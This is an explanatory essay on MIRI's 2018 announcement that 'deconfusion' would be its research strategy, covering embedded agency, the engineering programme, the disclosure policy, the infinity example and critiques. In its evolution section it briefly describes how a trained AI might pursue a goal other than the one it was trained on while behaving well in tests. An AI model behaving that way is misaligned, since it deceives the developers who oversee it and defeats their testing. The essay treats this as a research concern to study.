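# Deconfusion as MIRI's research strategy, announced in 2018

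## MIRI and its announcement of November 2018

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of artificial intelligence more capable than people. On 22 November 2018 it published a blog post by its executive director, Nate Soares, titled *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. Soares (2018) wrote that MIRI's research aimed at "deconfusion", which he described as making it possible to think about a topic without continually talking nonsense. He also described software-based research projects that MIRI had begun in 2017, and announced that the institute would now keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

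Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the development of AI. He came to worry that future systems could endanger humanity, and by 2005 the institute had shifted its focus to that danger. It took the name MIRI in 2013. In 2018 it was still small but growing fast. MIRI (2018) told donors in its end-of-year appeal that it would spend about $3.5 million that year, up from $2.1 million in 2017, and expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019. Much of the new money came from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker, and from people who had made money from cryptocurrency. MIRI (2018) reported in its summer update that two anonymous Ethereum investors had each given just over $1 million, one in 2017 and the other in 2018. Soares counted only three other dedicated teams on the technical side: the Center for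 Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and the safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

All four worked on *alignment*, the problem of making a highly capable AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. MIRI has also described this more plainly as understanding how to "aim" future general-purpose systems at known goals. MIRI was concerned with *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), an AI system that can reason across domains at least as well as people. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which beat champions at chess and Go, are not AGI because each can reason only about its own board game.

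In 2018, as now, the dominant way to build capable AI was to train neural networks by *gradient descent*. A neural network uses a great many adjustable numbers to turn an input into an output. The training program measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out which small change to each number would reduce that error, makes the changes, and repeats the process many times. The network gets better at its task, but nobody has designed the method it uses to reach its answers, and that method is hard to work out from the numbers. Soares thought that an AGI built this way would be too opaque to align in practice, and much of the work MIRI began in 2017 was a search for an alternative.

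### Agent Foundations and embedded agency

MIRI's earlier approach was mathematical. *Our new technical research agenda overview* announced MIRI's research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, in December 2014. The agenda has been called "Agent Foundations" since 2016. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) named three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals its makers choose, specifying goals worth pursuing, and ensuring that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. They gave reliability the most attention because it raised the most questions that researchers could work on without an AGI to examine.

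Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model for this work. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player that searches the tree of possible moves and replies. The full tree is far too large to build, but programmers who understand the idea know exactly what their practical shortcuts approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to give the field of general intelligence the same sort of foundation. They granted that in many fields working applications had come before the theory, but argued that where mistakes can kill people, some of the theory has to come first.

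By 2018 MIRI described most of this work as the study of *embedded agency*. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the term with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He acts on it only through a controller, observes it only through a screen, can hold the entire game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Existing theory handles Alexei well. Marcus Hutter's mathematical model AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those that a shorter program can describe, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clean boundary between herself and her surroundings, is smaller than the world she must model, can reason about and alter herself, and consists of parts that may come to work against her. The paper derives four research problems from her situation: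 how such an agent should decide, how it can model a world too big to fit in its head, how it can build a more intelligent successor it can trust, and how it can keep its own parts from pursuing goals of their own.

In one puzzle from their section on decisions, an agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will not take the ten, the probability of taking the ten is zero, and the usual formula for the expected result of that action requires dividing zero by zero. An agent that reasons by logical proof does worse. It searches for proofs about what each choice would yield, takes the five if it finds a proof that the five yields more, and otherwise takes the ten. If it found a proof of the statement "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing", it would take the five. The first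 half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic a conditional whose "if" part is false counts as true. The statement would therefore be true if it were provable, and the agent can work this out. By Löb's theorem, for any statement, a system that can prove "if this is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. So the agent, given enough time to search, proves the statement and takes the five. The underlying problem is that the everyday phrase "what would happen if I acted otherwise" has no satisfactory formal definition for a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about.

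### The research programme begun in 2017

In the spring of 2017, MIRI's senior staff revised their estimates of how long it would be until AGI. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that they now thought shorter timelines more likely, partly because AlphaGo had beaten the best human players without any large conceptual advance. The staff did not agree on a date, but on average they had moderately raised the probability of AGI before 2035. The same post said that MIRI would spend the year on some "very preliminary and exploratory" directions and would keep that work private at least through late 2017. MIRI (2017) also advertised for software engineers on 30 April, the day the post appeared.

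The ideas were somewhat older. Soares traced them to separate proposals by Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and himself, and said Fallenstein's predecessor work began about three years before the 2018 post. At least one direction drew heavily on alternatives Soares had been considering in 2015. The 2017 programme is separate from MIRI's machine learning agenda, another departure from Agent Foundations, which MIRI's *New paper* (2016) had introduced with the promise of about half the researchers' time. That agenda was a public survey of eight research areas concerned with how to align learning systems, while the details of the 2017 programme have remained largely private.

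In 2018, outsiders learned little about its content beyond three themes in Soares's post. The most ambitious was a search for entirely new low-level foundations for optimization, the process by which a system finds good solutions to a problem, as an alternative to gradient descent. MIRI wanted methods that would apply as broadly as gradient descent but people could understand and align from the start. It did not expect them to compete on speed or convenience, and Soares warned that they would not be distinguishing cat pictures from other pictures any time soon. He conceded that there were many foolish or doomed ways to attempt this, and said only that MIRI's approach had "a shot".

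Another theme was to find parts of cognition that can be "very transparent as cognition", meaning that a person looking at the system could see what thinking it was doing as well as what arithmetic. Soares ruled out a return to hand-written rules and symbols, which had given older AI programs a kind of transparency. He also did not want to lose contact with "subsymbolic" processing, the kind found in neural networks, where no single number stands for anything a person would recognise. He did not say where between these two approaches the researchers were looking. The remaining theme was to run experiments on alignment problems "deeper" than any that researchers had so far put into a computational environment. He named none of the experiments, but elsewhere in the post he said the work might shed light on questions such as whether there is a loophole-free way to set an upper limit on the amount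 of optimization inside an optimizer.

MIRI's view of how AGI development could go well helps explain the first theme. In its December 2017 fundraising post, MIRI (2017) argued that developers would need to be able to explain what every part of an AGI system was doing and why the parts were safe together. It did not expect most approaches to AGI to let developers gain this understanding later without delays of several years. In MIRI's view, somebody therefore had to steer the field early towards designs people could understand, and it presented its research as a contribution to that.

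The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a language popular with mathematically minded programmers, and often thought about it in terms of type theory. A type is a label for the kind of thing a piece of a program takes in and gives back, and type theory is the branch of logic that studies such labels. In Haskell, the computer checks that the types fit together before the program runs, and a programmer can express much of the intended design in them. This suited a group that wanted theoretical abstractions to govern what it built. It also gave programmers quick feedback ("did my code type-check?"), which Soares described to recruits as one of the attractions of the job. Six days after the post, MIRI (2018) announced that Edward Kmett, who maintained a large share of the libraries around Haskell's core, had joined the staff.

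### Why MIRI wanted engineers

Agent Foundations had needed people who could work independently on problems that nobody had yet formulated properly. Soares wrote that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with a "relatively atypical" breed of mathematician, whose taste in problems had to match the existing staff's very closely. He gave two reasons why this had changed. The new work involved building software to test the researchers' intuitions, and infrastructure to make the tests quick to repeat, so good programmers could now contribute. The senior researchers also thought they understood the area well enough to point newcomers in useful directions. MIRI had already said in December 2017 that it could use people to implement the experiments it wanted to run, not just researchers who could work very independently.

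MIRI planned to add about ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers. Soares asked for the ability of a high-end Google programmer but did not require a doctorate or research experience. To find such people, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a neighbouring organisation that teaches reasoning skills, ran eight "AI Risk for Computer Scientists" workshops in 2018. By late November the workshops had produced one full-time research hire and about ten candidates with good prospects of joining. A year into the plan, the research staff had grown by only two, and MIRI called the target of ten doable but ambitious. The claim that engineers' hours would convert efficiently into research progress rested on MIRI's own judgement, since the post gave no example of this.

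### The 2018 post as a document

The announcement carries Soares's name, but a footnote describes it as an amalgam by various MIRI staff. Soares endorsed it, supplied many of its themes and wrote "a decent number of the words". In the text, "I" therefore refers to Soares, while "we" sometimes means MIRI as a whole and sometimes only "many of us". He reports disagreement within MIRI on some matters, including timelines.

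In the post's four parts, Soares sets out the old and new research, explains deconfusion and why he thinks alignment requires it, defends the disclosure rule and lists its drawbacks, and invites the reader to apply for a job. The last part covers salaries, holidays, relocation to Berkeley and the pleasures of the work. Near the start, he says that one purpose of the post is to "make the case for interested software engineers to join our team". The timing also served MIRI's annual fundraiser, which opened four days later, and MIRI (2018) announced the post and the fundraiser together in its newsletter. The fundraiser had a main target of $500,000 and a higher one of $1.2 million for faster growth, and it raised $946,981 from 345 donors. So the fullest account of the strategy is also a piece of recruitment, written by people who needed applicants and money. It is good evidence of what MIRI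 believed, but much weaker evidence that the research was going well. To his credit, Soares spends several paragraphs on the problems secrecy would cause, including for fundraising.

### Method, programme and policy

Deconfusion at MIRI was broader than the 2017 programme and did not require Haskell or the secrecy of the disclosure rule. Agent Foundations continued alongside the newer work, with Scott Garrabrant as its research lead, and Soares described both as deconfusion, approaching the same sort of problem from different angles. He added that anyone who did not find MIRI's earlier theory appealing would probably not care for the new projects either. Unlike the newer work, Agent Foundations remained largely public. Demski and Garrabrant completed the *Embedded Agency* series online in the same month as the announcement, and MIRI's fundraising appeal listed half a dozen other recent results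 that anyone could read.

The disclosure rule was also distinct from the programme. Soares applied it to most results discovered within MIRI, whereas the fundraising appeal describes it as a policy for the new directions, and even there it allowed for releases. MIRI could have run the same software experiments and published them, or kept its theorems private.

The distinction matters because the evidence bears on different parts of MIRI's strategy. Soares's main example in support of deconfusion is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that MIRI published in 2016. It came out of Agent Foundations, before the 2017 programme, and was published openly, so it cannot show that engineers would speed the work up or that secrecy would help. MIRI scaled back the 2017 programme in 2020, which counts against a particular bet on software and new foundations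 for optimization, but much less directly against the idea that researchers should first clarify their concepts. A donor who declines to fund work that outsiders cannot inspect objects to the disclosure rule, but may not object to deconfusion.

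## What MIRI meant by deconfusion

Soares loosely defined deconfusion as "something like" making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". MIRI used the word both for this work and for the clarity it brings. Soares asked readers to be patient because he had found the full idea hard to get across, and he explained it mostly through examples.

### Infinity plus eight

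One example came from his own childhood. At ten, Soares was confused about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and about what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides of the equation. Written out, the child's reasoning is:

∞ + 8 = ∞

8 = 0

Each line seems to follow by ordinary arithmetic, yet the result is absurd, and the child cannot tell which step went wrong.

Soares thought that even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused in the same way. According to *Georg Cantor*, a study of the nineteenth-century mathematician who changed this, people had taken the puzzle as a reason to reject infinite numbers. The sum of two positive numbers should be larger than either, but adding a finite number to an infinite one seemed to leave the infinite number unchanged, so infinite numbers looked inconsistent. Cantor replied that this argument assumed what it needed to prove,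 that infinite numbers must obey the same arithmetic as finite ones.

Cantor's theory compares the sizes of collections by pairing their members. Someone who cannot count can still check that a table has as many forks as knives by putting one fork beside each knife, and the same test works for infinite collections. The list 1, 2, 3, … can be paired with the list 9, 10, 11, … by matching each number n in the first with n + 8 in the second, so that 1 goes with 9, 2 with 10, and so on. Every number in either list has exactly one partner, so the lists are the same size. But the first list is the second with eight extra numbers, 1 to 8. Adding eight members has left the size unchanged, which is what "infinity plus 8 is infinity" means.

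The child's mistake is subtracting infinity from both sides, because infinity minus infinity has no single answer. If you start with all the counting numbers and remove every one, nothing remains. Removing only 9 and everything above it leaves eight numbers, and removing only the even numbers leaves the infinitely many odd ones. Each time, you have removed a collection exactly as large as the one you started with, but the remainders are 0, 8 and infinity.

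Cantor also had another sort of infinite number, the ordinals, which describe order rather than size. Suppose an endless queue has a first person, a second person and so on. If eight people join at the front, the queue has the same form as before. If they stand behind everyone else, it now has a last person. Cantor could use ordinals to show that adding a finite number to an infinite one sometimes does change it. "What is infinity plus 8?" had been at least two questions, one about how many and one about what order. Once people could ask them separately, a student could work out the answers and check them by proof.

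Mathematicians still had more than one possible theory after they became less confused about infinity. Mancosu (2009), in *Measuring the Size of Infinite Collections of Natural Numbers*, asked whether Cantor's theory was inevitable. He used Galileo's puzzle about the square numbers, which can be paired off with all the counting numbers even though they are only some of them. Błaszczyk, in *Galileo's paradox and numerosities*, presents a rival theory that keeps the rule that a part is always smaller than the whole. In this theory the counting numbers have an infinite size, α, which obeys the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so α + 8 is larger than α, and subtracting α from it leaves 8. The child's subtraction was therefore fine, and the mistake was in the first line of the argument. Neither theory leads to 8 = 0, and a mathematician can choose between them knowing what each one gives up.

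### Conversations about AI in 1998

Soares's other example came from his own field. He wrote that conversations about the risks of AI often went in circles in 1998, and that some people who later became serious thinkers about the subject said things that now sound confused. He included Yudkowsky and Anna Salamon, the president of the Center for Applied Rationality and a MIRI board member. The remarks he listed included "we could just unplug it" and "the economy's already superintelligent". Another was that no machine could be dangerously smarter than people, because people are Turing-complete. This means that with unlimited time and paper they could carry out any computation a machine can. Soares did not explain the flaw in this argument, but it ignores speed. A calculation that takes a computer a second could take a person with a pencil longer than a lifetime.

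Soares thought that by 2018 a 14-year-old could avoid repeating these arguments by reading *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He saw the book as evidence that people had made progress since 1998 and that newcomers could benefit from that progress.

Another remark on the list, that an AI smart enough to kill us would also be smart enough to see that it shouldn't, is a weaker example than infinity. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, report that the psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument in 2018, that any AI intelligent enough to cause a catastrophe would also be intelligent enough to understand the nuances of the goals people had given it. The usual reply, which is a good one, is that a system can understand what people meant without having any motive to do it. But nobody can prove this to a sceptic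 the way a teacher can show a student that two lists pair off. Pinker may have been wrong without talking nonsense, and in discussions of AI risk it is easy to call people confused when they only disagree.

### Handing clarity on

Soares recalled that by twenty he could think coherently about infinity because Cantor and others had worked out the concepts and passed them on. He was not as good a mathematician as the best of 1700, but he was less confused about infinity than they were. He hoped that a small group could do the same for alignment and pass its understanding on to whoever would need it. The researchers might have good intuitions long before they could explain them, as he thought Faraday had about electromagnetism before Maxwell found the equations.

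Soares also believed that deconfusion had to come before persuasion. Someone in 1998 with a strong and correct feeling that AI was dangerous would have struggled to convince good scientists, who would have rightly noticed the nonsense in the argument. He observed that concern about AI spread among machine learning researchers only after its main proponents had clarified their own concepts. He may be right about the order of events, but it does not show that the clearer concepts caused the concern to spread. Machine learning was also advancing quickly in those years, and that alone could have made its researchers more worried.

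Soares therefore saw a paper as "an artifact witnessing that deconfusion", and thought that writing it could make its authors a little less confused as well. He described MIRI's paper on logical induction this way, and cared less about any particular theorem in it than about researchers now being able to write down a kind of theory they previously could not. He complained that AI had no journal or conference where researchers could announce that they used to be confused about something and now understood it slightly better. He thought part of the difficulty was that new understanding usually sounds obvious once stated. He also apologised that his own academic papers had poorly explained what he had been confused about.

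In a 2016 passage that Rice and Manheim quote, Yudkowsky similarly predicted that the techniques people could actually use in a safe AI would have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, and that reviewers would think they could have invented them. He thought most of the benefit would come from stating problems clearly enough for other people to see that they were open.

Plenty of useful safety research is not deconfusion. Soares gave the example of work to improve the robustness scores of current systems, which measure how well a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or someone has tampered with them. A team can often raise these scores by training a network on more varied examples, without learning more about why the network behaves as it does. Soares said that MIRI got excited about results for the understanding they brought, not for the engineering power they gave.

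Deconfusion can succeed without producing a complete theory. Rice and Manheim distinguish it from two more ambitious goals that people have attributed to MIRI's theoretical work: a theory of rational agents precise enough to build an AI from the ground up, and a theory precise enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, however it works inside. The argument for deconfusion is that becoming much less confused may help researchers find ways of making AI safe, even if they end up with an imprecise theory or none at all. This goal is more modest, but it has no obvious end point.

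In a statement that Soares included in the post, Salamon wrote that without the concept of deconfusion, MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane". MIRI had got very excited about logical induction, which involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering, and had anxiously checked that it was not dangerous before releasing it. It spent most of its time on basic concepts and largely left politics and outreach to others. Seen as deconfusion, the same behaviour looked to her like a direct attempt at the critical problem, with "a fighting chance" of success. Soares agreed that MIRI's strategy made little sense without the idea. Salamon sat on the board and was hardly a neutral judge, but critics who reject the concept can cite her remark as readily as supporters can.

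In a footnote, Soares sent readers to a 2017 essay by Carrick Flynn on careers in AI policy and strategy, which also tried to name this sort of work. According to the entry *Disentanglement research* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Flynn coined that phrase for research in a field whose core concepts, questions and methods are still under-defined. He named Bostrom as someone skilled at it. Flynn was writing about policy, so MIRI's mathematics was not the only field that needed such work. Lee Sharkey replied to Flynn that the idea seemed valid but could do with some disentangling itself, because so much depended on it and people were so uncertain about how to identify the skill.

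### What would not count?

Adam Shimi's *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion* (2021) tried to make Soares's definition more exact. Shimi, who had discussed the original meaning with Soares, described deconfusion as dissolving confusion by reducing the subject to ideas you understand better, "with an application in mind". The application can be anything, including plain curiosity. Researchers use it to decide which version of a concept to look for, since Shimi did not think the aim was to find a concept's true essence. Demski, at MIRI, held a similar view. Rice and Manheim quote him as saying in 2018 that he did not believe there was a true notion of intelligence out in the world, and that he was still confused about something even after accepting this.

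Shimi noticed how much work the word "accidentally" does in the original definition. Confused people seldom know exactly what they are confused about, and if they could say it crisply they would already have made a start on fixing it. So he listed some signs to look for:

- You say one thing today and the opposite tomorrow.
- You have many intuitions about a concept but can find no common core.
- You slide from one meaning of a word to another without noticing.
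- Your intuitions cover only a small fraction of the cases the concept should cover.
- Your disagreements with other people never reach a point that would settle them.
- The words available to you seem to divide up the world in the wrong places.

The ten-year-old's use of "infinity" shows several of these at once. The child sometimes means an amount, sometimes a number you can subtract, and sometimes a point that counting never reaches.

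Shimi also described what a researcher might produce. A "handle" fixes a concept so that people can examine and criticise it. It can be a mathematical definition, a list of examples or even a story. A "language" supplies the building blocks for handles, and a "translation" connects the confusing subject to one that people already understand, as Claude Shannon did when he linked electronic circuits to Boolean logic.

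One of Shimi's exclusions rules out part of Soares's own example. If a good textbook already answers your question and you haven't read it, Shimi does not count your trouble as the kind of confusion he means. This excludes the young Soares, whose difficulties with infinity ended when he learned the existing mathematics, but not the mathematicians of 1700, who had no such textbook. Soares used "deconfusion" for both the discovery and its spread from person to person, while Shimi mostly kept the word for the discovery.

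In the comments, Steven Byrnes asked Shimi whether there was any good alignment research that he did not classify as deconfusion. Shimi said there was, including proposed solutions such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, research on the inner workings of neural networks once the researchers knew what they were looking for, and most work on already-defined problems. But he granted that deconfusion "almost always plays a part", because alignment had no shared framework that did the clarifying for everyone.

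His answer gives the term a boundary, but most projects fall partly on each side of it, because nearly every alignment researcher does some deconfusion at the start and then moves on to something else. *Deconfusion*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this debate took place, gives the term both a narrow sense, a specific branch of alignment research, and a broad one that applies to any domain. Rice and Manheim report a related objection from Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, that work on the safety of machine learning systems also makes people less confused, so MIRI's theoretical agenda might not be the best way to do that. Almost everybody can agree that deconfusion in the broad sense is worthwhile, but that doesn't show that MIRI had chosen the right things to be less confused about.

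### Whether an outsider can tell

The definition does little to help a donor or fellow scientist judge whether MIRI was succeeding. Soares acknowledged that people had to judge the understanding behind MIRI's results mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what it let anyone do. When he said that MIRI had a history of success at this kind of research, he added "according to me, at least".

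He judged his own confusion by introspection. If somebody pressed him to explain what he meant by "optimization" or "aiming", he would have to be careful to avoid nonsense, and he took this as a sign that he was still confused. This is a reasonable way to find confusion but a poor way to rule it out, because a researcher who has merely grown used to a private vocabulary will explain themselves fluently and feel that things have become clearer, just like one who has really understood something.

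When Rob Bensinger (2018) shared the post on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*, a reader, John Maxwell, replied that he supported the goal but thought MIRI was confusing itself with the word "optimization". In machine learning, he wrote, the word nearly always means finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function. MIRI sometimes used it that way and sometimes to mean an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences, and Maxwell doubted that the two had much in common. Whether or not he was right, an outsider could raise the problem because MIRI had published its wording.

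Shimi thought deconfusion was easier to check than its fuzzy reputation suggested, and even more falsifiable than most formal fundamental research. He proposed asking whether a handle fits the intuitions it started from and whether it helps with the application. The first check depends largely on the judgement of the people who hold those intuitions. The second is much better, provided that failure in the application would be visible. It hardly rules anything out if the researcher only wants to satisfy his curiosity. It would be very demanding if the application were aligning an AGI, but nobody in 2018 had an AGI to try the concepts on.

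The infinity example suggests another check that does not depend on how anyone feels. Researchers could teach the new concepts to people who had no part in developing them and see whether those people get better at answering questions whose answers can be verified independently. Students who learn Cantor's theory pass this test easily. MIRI could have invited the same test of its own concepts, but only of those it was willing to publish.

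## The argument that alignment was too confused to solve directly

MIRI thought alignment was in roughly the state that infinity had been in before Cantor. People could discuss it at length, but their concepts were too poor for them to say exactly what the problem was. Soares never set out his reasons as a formal argument, but they fit together in four steps:

1. People will eventually build AI that brings enormous amounts of optimization to bear on the real world. The more powerful it is, the more precisely they have to aim it.
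2. Present concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" cannot support that precision, even in the hands of researchers who care a lot about safety.
3. Developers can reach AGI without better concepts, by making changes and keeping whatever works.
4. Somebody therefore has to improve the concepts before AGI arrives, or developers will have a very powerful system that they do not know how to aim.

Few people in the field would dispute that developers can make progress towards AGI without understanding it, since they have largely been doing so. The claims about precision are more contentious. Soares's direct evidence that the concepts were inadequate was his own trouble explaining them, which is weak support for a claim about the whole field, and he relied more on examples.

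Soares also thought that more resources could not easily speed up the work. He called naming the alignment problem "a serial challenge", because people can clear up some confusions only after they have cleared up others. With infinity, for example, nobody could properly ask whether eight more people change the order of an endless queue until someone had separated order from size. This is a good reason to start early, but it is harder to reconcile with MIRI's plan to hire engineers, who might shorten each stage but could not run the stages in parallel.

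Even if the concepts had to come first, a small group might not be able to improve them in time. Soares was hopeful because of MIRI's earlier results, its staff's interest in foundational questions, and the activity in machine learning, which he expected to prompt new ideas. Many of the staff had backgrounds in physics, and the programmers tended to like formal logic and type theory. These points suggest that MIRI's people suited the work, but not how many confusions they would have to resolve to reach a usable account of alignment.

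### What MIRI meant by a "straight shot"

MIRI saw its research as the most direct work available on alignment, rather than as philosophy to be done before alignment. Soares described it as "a straight shot at the core research problems" and contrasted it with outreach and field-building, which he thought made up a large majority of the research activity motivated by concern about AGI. He said MIRI was not alone in working directly on these problems, and named Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, as a top-tier researcher who was "doing exactly that", although Christiano's methods were very different.

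MIRI thought it was premature to engineer a solution to a problem that nobody could state. Soares wrote that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and he believed alignment might start to look significantly easier once someone had named the problem. He hoped to name only the problem of what developers would need to aim an AGI at a limited task, and he set aside the harder job of building one that could act for humanity on its own.

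### Evolution

Natural selection produced general intelligence without any understanding to guide it. Genes that led their carriers to leave more descendants became more common, and over many generations this led to human brains. Soares called the process hill-climbing, which means making a small change, keeping it if the result scores better, and repeating. Gradient descent works in a similar way, so he saw no reason why developers could not also reach AGI without understanding what they were doing.

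Evolution selected for reproduction, but it gave people goals that merely went along with reproduction in the past. A taste for sugar and fat helped people survive when both were scarce, and it now leads them to buy ice cream. Sex used to lead fairly reliably to children, but people now use birth control to have sex without conceiving. As people became cleverer, they found ways of satisfying their goals that did nothing for their genes.

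Soares worried that the same thing would happen in AI. A training program scores a network on its outputs, and networks with different internal goals might score equally well. Developers would not be able to tell from the scores which goal their network had. The difference might not show until the system became more capable or met situations unlike those it had trained on.

The single example of evolution is enough to show that strong selection for one thing can produce a mind that pursues another, but it is much weaker evidence about how often this happens or whether developers could prevent it. Nobody supervised evolution, whereas developers choose the training examples, test the system on new ones and can retrain it if they dislike the results. MIRI could fairly reply that these advantages help only when developers can recognise a wrong goal, and that a capable system might behave well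 in tests while pursuing one. The argument then depends again on how well people understand what an internal goal is.

### Deep Blue, AlphaGo and "the real world"

Soares used game-playing programs to show how quickly the available concepts became inadequate. Deep Blue searches through chess positions, and AlphaGo does something similar for Go. Intuitively, neither would try to take over the world, even on an implausibly large computer, because each reasons only about a board. AlphaGo looks for better places to put a stone and doesn't consider moves such as cutting off its opponent's electricity.

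Some of the difficulties of alignment seem to begin only when a system is "reasoning about the real world". Developers would like to know when a system has reached that point, but Soares could not say what the phrase meant, though he tried two definitions.

It might mean that the possibilities the system considers include reality itself. But ancient humans reasoned well about the world without suspecting that physical equations could describe it, so the true description of the universe was not among the possibilities they considered. It might instead mean that the system builds small models of the whole of reality. Then someone has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as such a model and a chess program's picture of the board does not. The explanation cannot be accuracy, because the program's picture is correct in every detail and the forest has no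 spirits in it.

Soares suspected that these questions were themselves confused, and he offered them to show where his understanding ran out. They do this well, but they are less convincing as evidence that the missing definition matters in practice. Nobody needs a definition to see that a language model answering people's email is dealing with the real world in a way that AlphaGo was not. A vague concept can be good enough for clear cases, so MIRI needed a reason to think that the dangerous cases would be unclear.

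### The rocket parable

In October 2018, a few weeks before the announcement, MIRI published *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky. It is set in a world where people have aircraft and are starting to speculate about space travel, but have not discovered calculus or Newton's laws and still think the Sun goes round the Earth. One character, Beth, works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, and another, Alfonso, cannot see the point of her job.

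Alfonso assumes that to reach the Moon you point the vehicle at it, take off and steer. Beth worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not go there. She cannot prove that every such design fails, and she does not know the right path, though she suspects that it curves. Her institute is trying to work out how to fire an ideal cannonball from an ideal cannon, on a perfectly round Earth with no air, so that it keeps circling the planet. When Alfonso objects that nobody will ever travel to the Moon by cannon, Beth agrees. She studies cannons because mathematicians already know how to describe the motion of cannonballs, and because anyone who could really plan a Moon landing would find her problem easy, so it alarms her that nobody can solve it.

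The cannonball problem corresponds to Newton's account of an orbit, and the institute's work on adding up ever smaller arrows corresponds to the beginnings of calculus. Yudkowsky named the problems after real ones at MIRI. "Tiling positions" comes from tiling agents, MIRI's term for the problem of an agent that builds successors it can trust, and "logical undiscreteness" comes from logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

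In the dialogue, Beth asks Alfonso to sketch the path his rocket will take, and he replies, "It goes from the Earth to the Moon." A proposal this vague is hard to criticize, because whenever someone finds a flaw, its author can say he meant something else. Beth uses mathematics so that one person can claim that a design behaves a certain way in a given situation and another can show that it doesn't. She does not expect proofs to guarantee a landing. She puts the present chance of success at about zero and is trying to raise it.

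The 2015 essay *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* grew out of an earlier draft of the dialogue and addresses a question MIRI often heard: what exactly goes wrong with the rocket if you don't develop calculus? It explains that a team without calculus would be bad at reasoning about trajectories in general, which would affect all of its designs. Similarly, MIRI did not have in mind a particular AI system that would crash for lack of a theory of logical uncertainty.

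The parable explains MIRI's position better than it supports it. Readers already know that Newton's physics exists and that Beth is on the right track, so they will side against Alfonso whatever he argues. In 2018, nobody knew whether intelligence had a comparably tidy theory, or whether working on MIRI's problems would lead to it. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* also points out that theory would have been only part of the job. Newtonian mechanics was useful for getting to the Moon but left many other problems to solve, and the detailed study of spacecraft trajectories did not really develop until the 1930s.

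The story also leaves out the reason for hurrying. A rocket that misses the Moon is an expensive failure, but engineers can learn from it, whereas MIRI's case requires some AI failures to be so bad that nobody gets to learn from them. Much of the dispute between MIRI and its critics is about whether mistakes in alignment can be corrected along the way. Alfonso comes close to this disagreement when he says that the pilot can simply correct the course during the flight. Beth answers that steering fins may stop working high up, so that a pilot could make small adjustments to a good course but could not turn round from a bad one.

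### How clearer concepts might make AI safer

Even if MIRI's researchers cleared up some of these ideas, it is not obvious how this would make anyone's AI safer. Rice and Manheim distinguish four explanations of how it might, and they found that people arguing about MIRI's theoretical work often had different ones in mind.

The least ambitious argument for the research is "incidental utility", that it turns up some useful things whether or not it deserves priority over other work. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, defended decision theory this way, saying it helps us understand how an AI might fail because of a flawed decision procedure. The "deconfusion" argument is also that there is little hope of aligning advanced AI without clearer concepts. "Precise specification" requires a theory exact enough to build an aligned AGI from, and "prediction" requires one that covers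 any agent. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who made the case for prediction, though John Wentworth, a researcher outside MIRI, was working towards it.

The 2018 post relies on deconfusion, and Rice and Manheim cite the post on this point. Soares wrote that most of the staff did not expect solutions to alignment to compress nearly as well as calculus or Maxwell's equations. But the 2017 programme's search for new foundations for optimization looks more like precise specification, because it needed theory good enough to build with. Someone who thinks that search was hopeless can still accept that the concepts needed work.

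Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that an imprecise theory would not be enough. As Rice and Manheim explain his objection, you can build further theories on a precise one. In economics, a precise theory would let you start with people's preferences, derive how markets behave, and go on from there to inflation and recessions. An imprecise theory works more like an analogy. It helps with the thing it describes, but the errors grow too large if you build another layer on top. Shah expected MIRI's theories always to be imprecise in this way, and a theory of ideal reasoning is several layers away from a working AI system.

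The lesson Soares drew from evolution is a reasonable answer to Shah, because it shows that an imprecise idea can be useful. It contains no equations, but developers can learn from it that a system can score well on a goal in training and then pursue a different one, and that they should look for this. This reply is awkward for MIRI, though, because the more that rough ideas can improve safety, the less reason there is to think that aiming an AGI requires very precise ones.

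### Whether "optimization" is one thing

John Maxwell complained that MIRI used "optimization" in two senses, and both appear in the argument. When Soares writes of reaching AGI through gradient descent and other optimization techniques, he means a search for settings that produce a low error. The "enormous forces of optimization" that a finished AGI would exert are an agent's effects on the world.

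The argument still holds if each meaning gets its own word. A training process *selects* a system according to a score, and the resulting system may *steer* the world towards something other than that score. This wording makes the worry about evolution easier to follow, so Maxwell had found a real ambiguity but had not refuted anything that depended on it.

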